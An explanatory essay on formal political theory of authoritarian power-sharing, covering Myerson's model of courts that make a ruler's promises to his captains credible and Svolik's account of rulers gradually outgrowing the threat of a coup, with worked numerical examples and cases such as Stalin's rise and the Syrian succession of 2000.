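# How autocrats make promises to their allies credible, and whether AI would end the need

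## Why an autocrat's promises to his allies are hard to believe

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a state in which free and fair elections do not decide who governs. An autocrat still cannot govern alone. He relies on officers to command the troops, party secretaries to run the provinces, and ministers and police chiefs to carry out orders, and if enough of them desert him, he will fall. The ruler and the supporters who together with him hold enough power to keep the regime in place form the *ruling coalition*, and those supporters are his *allies*. He recruits and keeps them with promises of office, money and influence. Since the 2000s, political theorists have used formal models to study when allies can believe such promises, and whether parties, legislatures and councils help. If AI could replace soldiers, police and officials, a ruler might no longer need allies or have to promise them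 anything.

*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik 2012) illustrates the problem with the Syrian succession of 2000. Hafez al-Asad died that June after three decades in power. His son Bashar was 34 and had trained as an eye doctor. The constitution required a president to be at least 40, but parliament promptly lowered the age. Bashar could take office only because his father's lieutenants in the army, the security services and the Ba'ath Party supported him, and they could expect to keep their posts and influence in return. But once he was president, he could dismiss them and give their posts to people who owed their positions to him. Over the next few years he eased out much of the old guard.

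An autocrat's promise to reward his allies is hard to trust because they must help him first, and he may no longer need them when the reward is due. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) argues that a leader needs many people's active help to defeat his rivals but may be able to enjoy power without it afterward. He treats the resulting temptation to deny past supporters their reward as a central problem of politics. Allies can foresee this temptation, and if they expect the ruler to cheat, they have little reason to take risks for him. He can therefore lose their support even if he sincerely means to keep his promise.

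A supplier who ships goods before payment can sue if the buyer doesn't pay, but an autocrat's ally has no court that can force the ruler to keep his promises. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, quote Svolik's two starting premises, that dictatorships lack an independent authority able to enforce agreements among the main political actors and that violence ultimately settles their conflicts. Courts in autocracies do sometimes rule against the executive, and a ruler who ignores them may frighten investors or lose legitimacy, but he can still ignore them. The exception that Meng and colleagues give concerns autocracies inside a larger state. From the 1890s to the 1960s, the Democratic Party controlled state governments across the American South through voter suppression and coercion, but those governments were subject to the federal Supreme Court, which struck down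 their whites-only primaries in 1944. A national autocrat has no such court over him, and the freedom to act outside the law that makes him powerful also makes his promises hard to believe.

Each side therefore falls back on force. The ruler can dismiss, arrest or kill an ally, and the allies can try to replace the ruler, usually by a coup. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports Svolik's data on leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of the changes broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence.

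### Two problems of authoritarian rule

Svolik distinguishes two conflicts that every autocrat faces. The first is with the population, which he must keep from revolting (the problem of authoritarian control). The second is with the elites who rule alongside him (the problem of authoritarian power-sharing). Svolik's count of how rulers fell suggests that the second is more dangerous. Between 1946 and 2008, 303 rulers lost power by nonconstitutional means that Svolik could classify. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two in three, and popular uprisings removed 32, about one in ten.

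The two problems are connected, because a ruler who uses the army to put down protest also gives it the means to make demands on him or overthrow him. His promise to reward the soldiers afterwards is no more enforceable than his promises to anyone else. Gehlbach and colleagues find the same problem in other relationships, such as when a regime invites investors in and later seizes what they have built. Promises to allies differ because allies are close enough to the ruler to remove him.

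Coups oust autocrats less often than they once did. In the 1960s and 1970s, coups removed about half of all autocrats who lost power, according to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, which uses Svolik's data, updated to 2012. In the last decade of that data the share was below 10 per cent, and from 2010 to 2012 revolts accounted for one ouster in four. These shares cover every way of leaving office, so they are not directly comparable with Svolik's 205 in 303. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, attribute part of the decline to the changed aims of Western powers after the Cold War and to the shrinking number of military regimes, which had made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990.

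Coups may become rarer because allies trust the ruler or because they have lost the means to rebel, so a fall in coups does not show that allies have stopped mattering. Allies may also have less to lose from a rebellion than one would expect. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown*, found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime. In the others, the regime continued under a new leader. Allies can thus sometimes remove the ruler and keep the regime they benefit from, which makes their threat against him more credible.

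### The institutions in question

Most autocrats have bodies around them that, on paper, limit their power. A ruling party recruits and promotes officials, and in communist states a politburo, a small committee of senior leaders, leads the party. A junta is a committee of officers that governs after a coup. Monarchs have royal councils of relatives and notables. Many autocracies also have a legislature. All of these can serve as *power-sharing institutions*, through which a ruler and his allies meet, share information and divide power under rules.

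Legislatures, ruling parties and separate defence ministers are common in authoritarian regimes. Meng and colleagues count a legislature in 78 per cent of these regimes from 1945 to 1989, and in 92 per cent since 1990. In both periods, 68 per cent had a ruling party. Between 66 and 78 per cent, depending on the period, had a defence minister other than the ruler, which puts another person in charge of the armed forces. The count does not include juntas, politburos or royal councils.

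In these figures, an autocracy counts as having a legislature if at least one chamber exists, whatever that chamber has the power to decide. If nine in ten autocracies have one, its presence alone can hardly distinguish rulers who keep their promises from rulers who break them. Any effect must depend on other features of the legislature or on the people who sit in it.

### Commitment, equilibrium and expectations

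These theorists use *credible commitment* to mean a promise that others believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it, whether or not he is honest. Where no judge can punish him for breaking his word, only other people's responses can make him worse off. To work out how people will respond, theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a situation in which no one would gain by changing his own behavior while everyone else's stayed the same.

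Myerson describes a bleak outcome in which a leader's captains, the allies who bring troops to his side, expect no pay and therefore will not fight for him. Because they won't help him whatever he does, the leader has no reason to pay them. He keeps all the revenue until the next challenger defeats him. Everyone acts rationally, and their low expectations turn out to be correct.

The same people, in the same circumstances, may also have a better equilibrium open to them. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with a ruler and two allies, each of whom decides whether to defend him against a challenger. With illustrative numbers, say that the ruler's survival is worth 10 to each ally and that defending him costs an ally 6. The ruler survives for certain if both defend him, has one chance in four if only one does, and falls if neither does. One ally's expected gain then depends on the other:

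| | The other ally defends | The other ally holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **This ally defends** | 4 | −3.5 |
| **This ally holds back** | 2.5 | 0 |

An ally who expects the other to defend the ruler does better by joining in (4 against 2.5). If he expects the other to hold back, he does better by staying at home (0 against −3.5). So there are two equilibria, one in which both allies defend the ruler and one in which neither does. Which one occurs depends on what the allies expect of each other, since the costs and rewards are consistent with both. An event can shift the allies from one equilibrium to the other if it is *common knowledge*, meaning that each of them knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on.

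Rebellion has this structure too, with higher stakes. An officer who rebels with the rest of the high command has a fair chance of success, but if he rebels alone he can expect prison or death, so he will wait until he is confident that the others will join him. A ruler can exploit this by cheating his allies one at a time and in private. Each victim then knows only of his own grievance, and the rebellion they could have carried out together never starts.

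People also value a reward less the later and the less certain it is, which economists call *discounting*. In Myerson's model, an income of *y* per year that lasts until the next challenger appears is worth *y*/(δ + λ) today, where δ is the yearly discount rate and λ is the expected number of challengers per year. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and one challenger every five years, that income is worth four years' pay. With a challenger every year, it is worth slightly less than one year's pay. A ruler who expects more challengers must therefore promise more to buy the same loyalty. The ruler discounts too. He weighs the money he saves by cheating today against support he may lack later, so the longer he expects to go before needing that support, the more he is tempted to cheat.

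Disbelief can also help the leader in office, because allies have reason to doubt anyone who tries to lure them away. This is the main mechanism of selectorate theory, a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that Gehlbach and colleagues present in simplified form. A leader needs the support of a small winning coalition, drawn from a larger pool of eligible people. A challenger promises rewards to those who defect to him, but he cannot commit himself to keeping them on once he has won. If he needs 10 supporters and can choose them from a pool of 100, a defector has one chance in ten of remaining in favour, so the challenger must offer ten times what the incumbent pays. The incumbent can therefore hold his coalition together and keep 90 per cent of the revenue. Meng and colleagues do not call this arrangement power-sharing, because the allies receive only money and gain no means of stopping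 the leader from replacing them later.

### What could hold a ruler to his word

Mutual fear can restrain powerful people without any institution. In a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, which Gehlbach and colleagues summarise, politicians with fixed amounts of power may band together to eliminate others, but none can credibly promise to stop there. Take three politicians with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The two weaker ones could remove the strongest, but the weakest will refuse because the other would turn on him next. The other pairs fail for the same reason, so the three leave one another alone. Now add a fourth politician with a power of 10. The first three, whose powers total 12, get rid of him because he could overpower any two of them if they removed the third. The modellers suggest that something like this happened to Lavrentii Beria, the Soviet security chief whom the rest of the leadership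 eliminated after Stalin's death. If the group also includes a fifth man with a power of 20, representing Stalin, all five are safe.

The politicians in this model know exactly how strong everyone is and see every move. Real allies often lack this information, which weakens the oldest answer to the problem, reputation. Myerson traces this answer to Xenophon, who attributed the rise of Cyrus the Great to his reputation for rewarding his captains generously after victory. Reputation restrains a ruler only if the people whose support he will want next hear about it when he breaks a promise.

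Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils ease the problems of commitment and monitoring that secrecy creates, but only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Myerson even argues that a leader gains from a court that can depose him. The allies' threat to rebel may not last, since a ruler can use his position to gather power at their expense. If he gathers enough, he moves from what Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, calls a contested dictatorship to an established one. Meng, who is more sceptical of institutions, argues in *Accessing the State* that they constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, and with it the means to challenge him.

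All of these writers give weight to the allies' power to hurt the ruler. They disagree about how far that power alone makes him keep his word, and whether institutions such as councils and parties add anything to it. This is difficult to settle by observation, because allies strong enough to restrain a ruler are also likely to be strong enough to make him accept a council or a party. A regime with a council and a ruler who keeps his word would look the same whether the council restrained him or his allies would have done so without it.

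## Myerson's argument that a leader gains from a court that can depose him

Myerson avoids this difficulty by using a model, where he can add a council without changing the allies' strength. His council is a *court* in the old sense, a regular gathering where a ruler's chief supporters, or captains, meet him and one another. It needs no judges or written rules, because its main function is to let each captain learn how the ruler has treated the others. He concludes that a leader competing for power cannot recruit the captains he needs to win unless he has a court that could depose him.

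### The price of a captain

The model describes an island whose ruler collects a revenue *R* each year. A leader becomes ruler by defeating the previous one in battle, and he stays in power by defeating each challenger who comes after. Challengers arrive at random, on average λ of them per year. If a leader has *n* captains and his rival has *m*, the leader wins with probability

*p* = *n*ˢ / (*n*ˢ + *m*ˢ)

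The scale parameter *s* determines how much having more captains helps a leader win. A leader with twice as many captains as his rival wins about 67 per cent of battles when *s* is 1, and about 74 per cent when it is 1.5. Myerson regards values below 1 as unrealistic for most battlefields. A "battle" can be any contest for power, even an election, if everyone on the island agrees on who won.

Fighting costs a captain *c* each time, and he can avoid the cost by staying at home, where he gets nothing. To bring him out, the leader promises him an income *y* for as long as the leader rules. The captain bears the cost now and receives the income only if his side wins. In that case his position is worth

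(*y* − λ*c*) / (δ + λ − λ*p*)

where δ is again the yearly discount rate. The top line is his yearly pay less the cost of the fighting he can expect to do in a year. The bottom line converts this yearly sum into a present value, allowing for his impatience and for the risk that a challenger will defeat his leader. He will fight if this value, multiplied by his side's chance of winning, is at least *c*. Rearranging the condition gives the lowest wage that makes a captain fight:

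*y* = *c*(δ + λ) / *p*

A leader must therefore pay captains more when fighting is costly or frequent, and less when their side is likely to win. A leader who can convince his captains that there are many of them can pay each one less.

Myerson assumes that a ruler needs his captains only on the day of battle, and he defends this with an example of how a ruler can raise revenue without them. Two peasants reach the same ripe field. If one claims the harvest and the other gives way, the claimant gains, but if both claim it, they fight and both lose. When an acknowledged ruler awards the field to one of them, the other gives way without soldiers to force him, because he expects his neighbour to insist on the award. People obey the ruler because they expect everyone else to. He can charge up to the value of the harvest for his decision and live on these fees until the next challenger arrives.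 Real rulers also need tax collectors and police every day, and Myerson turned to such officials in later work.

### What each kind of ruler can promise

Myerson compares three rulers who differ only in what happens when they cheat a captain. An *absolute ruler* deals with each captain separately. A captain he cheats will desert him, but the others don't hear of it and keep serving. His promise to pay *n* captains is believable only if paying all of them is worth at least as much to him as paying any smaller number, including zero.

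Under a *weak court*, the captains talk to each other. If the ruler cheats one of them, they all lose trust in him, and none will fight for him when the next challenger comes. But until then he stays in power and can keep all the revenue, which is worth *R*/(δ + λ) to him. The captains can believe his promise only if keeping it is worth at least that much to him.

With a *strong court*, a ruler who loses his captains' trust faces a challenge immediately, nobody defends him, and he is left with nothing. His promise is then believable as long as keeping it leaves him no worse off than having no power. Myerson suggests that an immediate challenge is the more reasonable assumption, because a challenger is likely to appear soon once everyone at court knows the ruler has no support.

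In Myerson's numerical example, revenue is 90 a year, the discount rate is 0.05, the cost of a battle is 5 and the scale parameter is 1.5. Challengers arrive once every five years on average, so the arrival rate λ is 0.2. If every rival brings 30 captains, a leader who also has 30 wins half his battles and must pay each captain 5 × (0.05 + 0.2)/0.5 = 2.5 a year. Wages then total 75 a year, which leaves the leader 15.

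That 15 a year, lasting until someone defeats him, is worth 15/0.15 = 100 to the ruler. If he cheats under a weak court, he has 90 a year until the next challenger, which is worth 90/0.25 = 360. The captains can work this out too, so they don't believe him. Choosing a different number of captains wouldn't solve the problem, because keeping his promises is worth at most 108.6 to him, with about 23 captains. An absolute ruler has the same temptation, since he too could stop paying everyone and live on the 90. Under a strong court, cheating would leave the ruler with nothing instead of 100, so the captains believe him and he can raise his force of 30.

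Before his first battle, a leader with a strong court has an even chance of winning something worth 100, so his prospects are worth 50. With a weak court or none, his prospects are worth nothing, because captains will follow him only if they have the power to depose him.

Against weaker rivals, the other two kinds of ruler can recruit some captains, though not many:

| | If the ruler cheats one captain | Keeping his promises must be worth at least | Largest rival force against which he can recruit |
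|---|---|---|---|
| **Absolute ruler** | That captain deserts him | What he would have if he paid any smaller number | 12 |
| **Weak court** | All desert him at the next challenge | 360 | 16 |
| **Strong court** | He falls at once | 0 | 38 |

The same gap appears in the share of revenue that a ruler can promise. Myerson proves that under a weak court this share is at most *p*λ/(δ + λ). In an even battle with the numbers above, the limit is 40 per cent, but 30 captains require 83 per cent.

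Long periods of peace widen the gap between strong and weak courts. When challengers are rare, holding power is worth more, so leaders compete for it with larger forces. But a ruler with a weak court is also more tempted to cheat, so his promises are worth less. If only one challenger came in a century, Myerson's formulas would put the equilibrium force under strong courts at about 115 captains, while a ruler with a weak court could support no captains against rivals who had more than 14.

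### Why competition favours the strong court

Absolute rulers can survive on the island as long as their rivals are no better organised. Against rivals with 12 captains, an absolute ruler can credibly keep about 13. A newcomer with a strong court would do best to bring about 31 captains against the same rivals, and he would win four battles in five. Once leaders have to expect opponents with forces that large, nobody will join an absolute ruler.

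The competition settles at 30 captains on each side. At that number, no leader would want to change the size of his following on the eve of battle. Myerson calls this a *negotiation-proof equilibrium*. He proves that absolute rulers and rulers with weak courts can recruit no one in this equilibrium if *s* is above about 0.76. He leaves the question open for lower values, where the number of captains matters less.

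The result depends on rivalry, because a leader accepts a strong court in order to defeat opponents who have one. A ruler who expected no more challengers would have no reason to want it. Even the leader in the example, who wants 30 captains on the eve of battle, would rather have 23 once he has won and no challenger is in sight. The court prevents him from making that cut, a restraint he would have chosen before the battle.

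### Why the captains believe complaints

A court can restrain the ruler only if the captains believe complaints they cannot check, since often only the ruler and the captain concerned know whether the ruler has paid. Myerson answers that a captain who complained falsely would lose his own future rewards. In the example, a captain in good standing between battles can expect rewards worth 10, after allowing for the battles he will have to fight. A complaint would turn the whole court against the ruler and reduce those rewards to nothing. The captain will therefore complain only when the ruler has already cheated him, because only then does he have nothing left to lose. He can even do so without speaking, since the others will infer that he was cheated if he stops coming to court.

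This shows that honest captains have no reason to lie, but a cheated captain has little reason to speak up, because his expected reward is zero whether he complains or not. He might prefer to keep quiet if a ruler could threaten him with something worse than lost pay, but the model leaves out such threats.

The other captains would let the ruler fall over someone else's grievance, even though they would lose their own future pay. As in the game with two allies, no captain will defend the ruler if he expects the others to hold back. A captain who stood by the ruler alone against a rival with 30 captains would bear the full cost of the battle for less than one chance in a hundred of winning. Similarly, if people expect only six captains to join a leader who is just starting out, none will, because even splitting the entire revenue among them would not repay them for such a dangerous fight.

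Myerson infers that any organisation whose leader depends on trust needs a place where its members can meet. He suggests that a clandestine group such as al-Qaeda may need a secure base for this reason. A leader who could not gather his active supporters, or regularly pay them and check their work, could not build the personal trust that makes people take serious risks for him.

### Why the ruler must not recruit freely

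If a ruler could freely replace his captains, he would have no reason to pay them. He could cheat them after each victory and hire others before the next battle. The captains at court therefore have to watch whom he recruits. They must also accept each recruit as one of their own, because a newcomer is safe only if they would all turn on the ruler for mistreating him.

An absolute ruler has no court to vouch for him, so he must reassure newcomers with money. Myerson calculates that such a ruler would have to pay a new captain *y*/λ in advance, or five years' wages if a challenger appears every five years. The payment is large enough to show that the ruler has not hired more captains than he will want to keep, but it does not let him keep a larger force than before.

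Medieval lords and vassals had a similar arrangement. A vassal swore to give his lord aid and counsel. Myerson interprets aid as support in battle and counsel as regular attendance at the lord's court, where the lord maintained his reputation with all his vassals.

The model does not allow for a captain who wants to become ruler, although Myerson mentions the danger of usurpation when a subordinate has a larger trusted following than his superior. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) take up this problem in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*. They point out that economists who study agreements no court enforces have always taken for granted who is the supervisor and who is the subordinate, and they argue that a theorist cannot do this when studying a dictatorship.

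### Why oligarchies stay smaller

Captains who can depose their ruler for not paying 2.5 could presumably threaten to depose him unless he paid 3, and the mathematics doesn't rule this out. What the captains treat as cheating depends on what they expect, and Myerson assumes that a leader can shape those expectations when he addresses his followers before their first battle. He also examines the opposite extreme, in which the captains insist on equal shares and govern together as an oligarchy, with no separate ruler.

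A single ruler can hire another captain for the lowest wage that will get him to fight, but oligarchs who share equally must give every newcomer as much as they have themselves, so they prefer a smaller group. Against rivals with 30 captains, oligarchs in the example would stop at 22. If all the competitors were oligarchies, each would have 18 members, who would receive 5 apiece, twice a captain's wage. But 18 oligarchs would defeat a ruler with 30 captains only about one time in three, by Myerson's formula for battles.

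The difference is smaller when war is frequent, because a larger group is then worth its cost, and larger when war is rare. If a challenger arrives less than once in twenty years, the oligarchs in the example always want a group smaller than their rivals', and the equilibrium size falls to zero. A leader therefore does best with a court that can remove him but is content with the wage he promised.

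### The personal constitution

Myerson uses the term *personal constitution* for the rules a leader must follow to keep his supporters' trust. These rules can bind an autocrat whom no written constitution restrains. Samuel Finer, a historian of government whom Myerson cites, found that even supposedly absolute monarchs such as Louis XIV had to respect aristocratic rights and their courtiers' privileges.

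A personal constitution protects only the people whom the courtiers count as their own. If the ruler cheats an outsider, the courtiers may see no reason to trust him less. Investors are often outsiders. In a model of investment and political liberalisation, Myerson argues that people may be afraid to invest under a ruler with unchecked power, because he runs little political risk by seizing their assets. Where people are free to speak and organise, the same seizure could cause a scandal or a crisis.

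The court can also enforce rules that have nothing to do with the captains' pay. Its members need only agree that a certain act would show they could no longer trust the ruler. Suppose a leader has sworn loyalty to a written constitution throughout his career, while gathering supporters. If he then breaks it, they may conclude that he will break his word to them as well. He will therefore obey the constitution because he fears losing his own faction. Myerson (2011), in *Toward a theory of leadership and state building*, describes the expectations between leaders and supporters as the fundamental political laws on which the enforcement of all other constitutional laws may rest.

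By the same reasoning, Myerson argues that a written constitution is in most danger when a leader is confident that his supporters will still trust him after he openly violates it. He considers new democracies especially vulnerable because their leading politicians may have built their followings through private violence or by diverting public money. Supporters who have always known them to act this way will not be shocked when they continue, and such leaders will not obey a new constitution that requires them to abandon the people who brought them to power.

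Myerson's historical examples are institutions that began as guarantees to rival elites. He traces the development of English common law to Henry II's need, around 1160, to assure former supporters of both sides in the civil war between Stephen and Matilda that they would be treated equally. In China around 980, the Song Empire expanded its civil service, which guaranteed a fair distribution of posts among the former courtiers of kingdoms it had absorbed. Both cases fit his argument, but he asserts, without demonstrating, that rulers kept these guarantees because they feared losing the elite's support.

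### From captains to officials

The ruler in the 2008 model needs help only in occasional battles, so the model can seem remote from modern government. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, applies the argument to officials whom a ruler needs all the time. His example is a provincial governor who can serve honestly, take bribes in secret or openly rebel. The ruler cannot observe the bribes, only crises in the province, which are more common under a corrupt governor but also happen under an honest one.

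To keep the governor honest, the ruler promises him large rewards later in his career and reduces them after every crisis. But the ruler cannot keep reducing them, because eventually the governor would do better to rebel. In Myerson's solution, the ruler summons the governor to court, where he cannot rebel, and leaves his dismissal partly to chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a rebellion would be worth 10 to the governor and that he must expect to lose 2 in each crisis to be deterred from corruption. The ruler must then owe him at least 12 before any crisis. If the debt is 13 when a crisis occurs, the ruler should reinstate him with a debt of 12 with probability 11/12, and otherwise dismiss him with nothing. The governor loses exactly 2 on average, and he never has a reason to rebel.

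The ruler, however, would rather dismiss the official every time, because he can sell the vacant post to a successor. The ruler can be trusted with this decision only if other high officials watch him make it. They can restrain him because his government depends on them, and if they stopped believing in their own future rewards, they would take bribes or rebel themselves. In this version, the ruler needs a court even when no challenger threatens him.

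In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, Myerson (2024) describes these delayed rewards as a debt of the state, which a ruler may try to escape by falsely accusing the official of misconduct. An official in a distant province therefore needs connections at the central court, so that other officials will hear of an unjust dismissal. Myerson gives this as one reason why strong states have always needed literate officials, who could keep up their connections by letter when they were too scattered to meet.

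Myerson makes a similar point about local landowners, who will invest in their districts only if they can appeal to the centre against a governor who threatens their property. In Spain's American empire, towns could take complaints against a governor to a regional court of royal judges or to the king's council in Spain. So the ruler's reputation at the centre could protect people far from the capital, if they could bring their complaints there.

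### Ivan the Terrible and Stalin

Myerson notes that some rulers, such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, turned on their own courtiers and stayed in power. He explains that an established tyrant can spread so much suspicion that his courtiers are afraid to act together. They may still meet at court, but each is as isolated as a captain under an absolute ruler.

In Myerson's model, such a regime should be weak in a crisis. He argues that every regime eventually faces an outside challenge, and that in the confusion of battle captains will serve loyally and take the initiative only if they have enough to gain from the regime's survival. He adds that nobody would help a man to power if they expected him to rule this way, so he treats these tyrannies as exceptions that could arise only because the ruler's early supporters misjudged him. After Stalin's death, the Soviet party elite obtained secure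 privileges, which Myerson considers closer to the normal pattern of authoritarian rule.

This defence is only partly convincing. Ivan inherited his throne as a small child, so he did not need to recruit followers to win it. Stalin did need allies, and they may well have misjudged him, but while their mistake explains his rise, it does not explain how he stayed in power. His regime survived the German invasion of 1941 only a few years after he had purged the army's high command. People may fight because they fear punishment or hate the invader, but the model includes only pay as a motive. Myerson partly concedes this when he writes that a new leader does not yet have the power to motivate supporters by threats of punishment alone, since an established ruler may have that power.

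The argument is therefore stronger on how leaders win power than on how they keep it. It also omits Boix and Svolik's condition for councils, that the allies must stay strong enough to rebel. In Myerson's model that strength never changes, because new challengers keep arriving and the ruler always needs captains to fight them.

Myerson's argument assumes that a leader's force comes from people he must motivate with future rewards. The lowest wage, *c*(δ + λ)/*p*, is above zero only because a captain loses something by fighting and is free to stay at home. If fear drove him into battle, or if machines took his place, the leader would owe him nothing afterwards and would gain nothing from a court that protected his claim. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital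 political institutions, unless people reinforce those institutions' local foundations.

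## Svolik's account of how rulers outgrow the threat of a coup

Myerson keeps the allies' strength fixed, whereas Svolik considers a ruler who can use his office to weaken them. In Svolik's 2009 model, the allies try to deter the ruler by threatening a coup. The regime is a *contested autocracy* as long as that threat is credible, and an *established autocracy* once the ruler can break his promises without fearing a coup.

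The allies therefore need to protect their troops and offices as well as their pay. If the ruler withholds this year's money, they can still use their troops and offices to demand next year's, but if he takes those too, they lose the means to enforce any later promise. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern 2016) contrasts this with theories in which a ruler and his allies bargain only over money.

### How small seizures succeed

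The ruler chooses whether to take some of his allies' power, and the allies then decide whether to stage a coup. They see his actions only imperfectly, and they can't be sure a coup would succeed. If it fails, they can expect to lose their posts and perhaps their lives. If they don't attempt one, the ruler keeps whatever he has taken and is stronger the next time he can take more.

Even a small risk that a coup will fail helps the ruler. Suppose the allies' position is worth 100 to them, a successful coup would preserve all of it, and a failed coup would leave them with nothing. If a coup has a 95 per cent chance of success, attempting one is worth 95. The ruler can then take something worth 4, because keeping the remaining 96 is better for the allies than attempting a coup. If a coup were certain to succeed, they would not accept even this loss.

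Now suppose that each seizure also reduces a coup's chance of success by four percentage points, for instance because a regiment has passed to an officer loyal to the ruler. Even if a successful coup would win back everything the allies had lost, they would hold back every time:

| Seizures already tolerated | Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of attempting a coup | Value of accepting one more seizure |
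|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95 | 96 |
| 1 | 91% | 91 | 92 |
| 5 | 75% | 75 | 76 |
| 10 | 55% | 55 | 56 |
| 20 | 15% | 15 | 16 |

By the last line, a coup is close to hopeless. If the ruler had tried to take all of this at once, the allies would have rebelled, because he would have left them with 16 while a coup was still worth 95.

These allies judge each seizure by itself. If they looked ahead, they would rebel over the first one, while their chances were still good. But real allies often can't tell whether a seizure has taken place. A ruler who replaces three garrison commanders may be building a personal following or just retiring old officers. Suppose he seizes more power in one year out of five, and suspicious transfers occur in 80 per cent of those years and in 20 per cent of the others. If his allies rebelled in every year with suspicious transfers, half of their coups would be against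 a ruler who had seized nothing that year.

Gehlbach and colleagues attribute the ruler's success in Svolik's model to this imperfect information combined with the commitment problem. The allies might accept a single transfer of power if they knew it was the last, but the ruler cannot bind himself to stop.

Uncertainty can also hurt a ruler who keeps his word. According to McGovern, a ruler in a contested autocracy stays in office until his allies come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that he is incompetent or untrustworthy. If the allies acted only on proof, they would not deter him from seizures that leave no evidence. They must therefore sometimes act on suspicion and risk removing a ruler who has done nothing to them.

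### Why few rulers complete the path

A ruler risks a coup each time he seizes more power, and the early seizures are the most dangerous because his allies are still strong. Even if he has an 80 per cent chance of getting away with each of ten seizures, he has only an 11 per cent chance of getting away with all ten. In Svolik's theory, personal dictatorship is therefore possible but unusual.

The theory also predicts that the risk of a coup declines with a ruler's years in office, and that the few who become established rule for much longer than the rest. Since insiders can no longer remove an established ruler, his time in office should end with his natural death, a popular uprising or foreign intervention.

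### What the length of rule reveals

Svolik argues that his theory accounts for the large variation in how long dictators last. McGovern reports that in Svolik's data on autocrats from 1946 to 2008, the median time in office was three and a half years and the mean was 7.2 years, while about 10 per cent of rulers lasted 20 years or more. If the risk of losing office had been the same every year, with the same median, only about 2 per cent would have lasted that long, so rulers who survive their early years are evidently safer than newcomers.

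But much of this difference comes from the first year. Without the rulers who fell in that year, the median rises to six years. If the risk had been constant after that, about 7 per cent of the remaining rulers would have reached 20 years, but the actual share is somewhat above 10 per cent. The risk therefore still declines, but far less steeply. A ruler who falls within months has hardly had time to accumulate power step by step, so the first-year losses do little to support Svolik's mechanism. These figures also combine all the ways of leaving office, whereas his first prediction is about coups.

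A falling risk of coups would not prove that individual rulers had grown stronger, either. If half of all new rulers faced a 30 per cent risk of a coup each year and the other half a 5 per cent risk, the average risk in the first year would be 17.5 per cent. After ten years, coups would have removed nearly all the more vulnerable rulers, and the average risk among the survivors would be about 6 per cent, even if each ruler's own risk had stayed the same.

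Rulers do seem to differ in this way from the start. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell find that how a ruler takes power affects how he loses it. Those who overthrow an entire regime with a strong and loyal coalition, as in a successful rebellion, are protected from most threats of forced removal. Such a ruler may last for decades because he began with reliable allies. To separate this explanation from Svolik's, a researcher would have to measure how each ruler's power changed in office.

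The way long-serving rulers leave office is another test. McGovern's three examples of exceptionally long rule are Stalin (30 years), Muammar Gaddafi (42) and Fidel Castro (50). None of them lost power to a coup. Stalin died in office, Gaddafi fell to an uprising with foreign air support, and Castro gave up power because of illness. But Alfredo Stroessner had ruled Paraguay for over 34 years when one of his own generals overthrew him in 1989. Habib Bourguiba of Tunisia lost power to his prime minister in 1987, after three decades, and the army forced out Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe in 2017, after 37 years.

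These three men may never have become established, or an established ruler may become vulnerable again as he ages. Stroessner was 76 when he fell, Bourguiba 84 and Mugabe 93, and allies who expect a ruler to die soon have to think about who will come next. Svolik's prediction is hard to refute unless researchers can identify established rulers by something other than their survival. Otherwise, they can call any ruler who falls to a coup contested after the fact. McGovern makes the related argument that the theory needs clearer definitions of "power" and "power grab".

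### Stalin's rise

Svolik's (2012) chapter *And Then There Was One!* opens with Stalin, who began as a minor figure among more famous revolutionaries. He gradually defeated his actual and potential rivals in the Soviet leadership and brought the main political institutions under his control.

Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, which gave him great influence over appointments. After Lenin's death in 1924, he governed with other senior Bolsheviks who could still outvote him. He first sided with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, who lost control of the armed forces in 1925. Stalin then joined Nikolai Bukharin against all three, and by the end of 1927 the party had expelled them. Bukharin lost his seat on the Politburo in 1929. Each time, Stalin's allies helped him remove someone they also opposed, which left fewer people who could have stopped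 him.

By the late 1930s Stalin no longer needed to build majorities. Nikita Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934 had been arrested and shot. At the end of June 1941, when Stalin had withdrawn to his country house after the German invasion, several Politburo members went there to ask him to lead a new defence committee. One of them, Anastas Mikoyan, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin seemed to think they had come to arrest him.

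Stalin's control over appointments fits Svolik's model well, since no single appointment was worth a confrontation and few outsiders could tell what it meant. His defeats of Trotsky and Bukharin fit less well, because the rest of the leadership saw them happen. Zinoviev and Kamenev knew what had happened to Trotsky in 1925 but did not foresee that they would be next.

Divide and rule may explain this part of Stalin's rise better than secrecy does. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model in which a ruler threatens to take money from any group that opposes him and give it to his supporters. Because he can make this threat to every group, he stays in power and keeps the revenue for himself. Stalin similarly offered one faction a share in the defeat of another, so he could weaken the coalition without hiding what he was doing.

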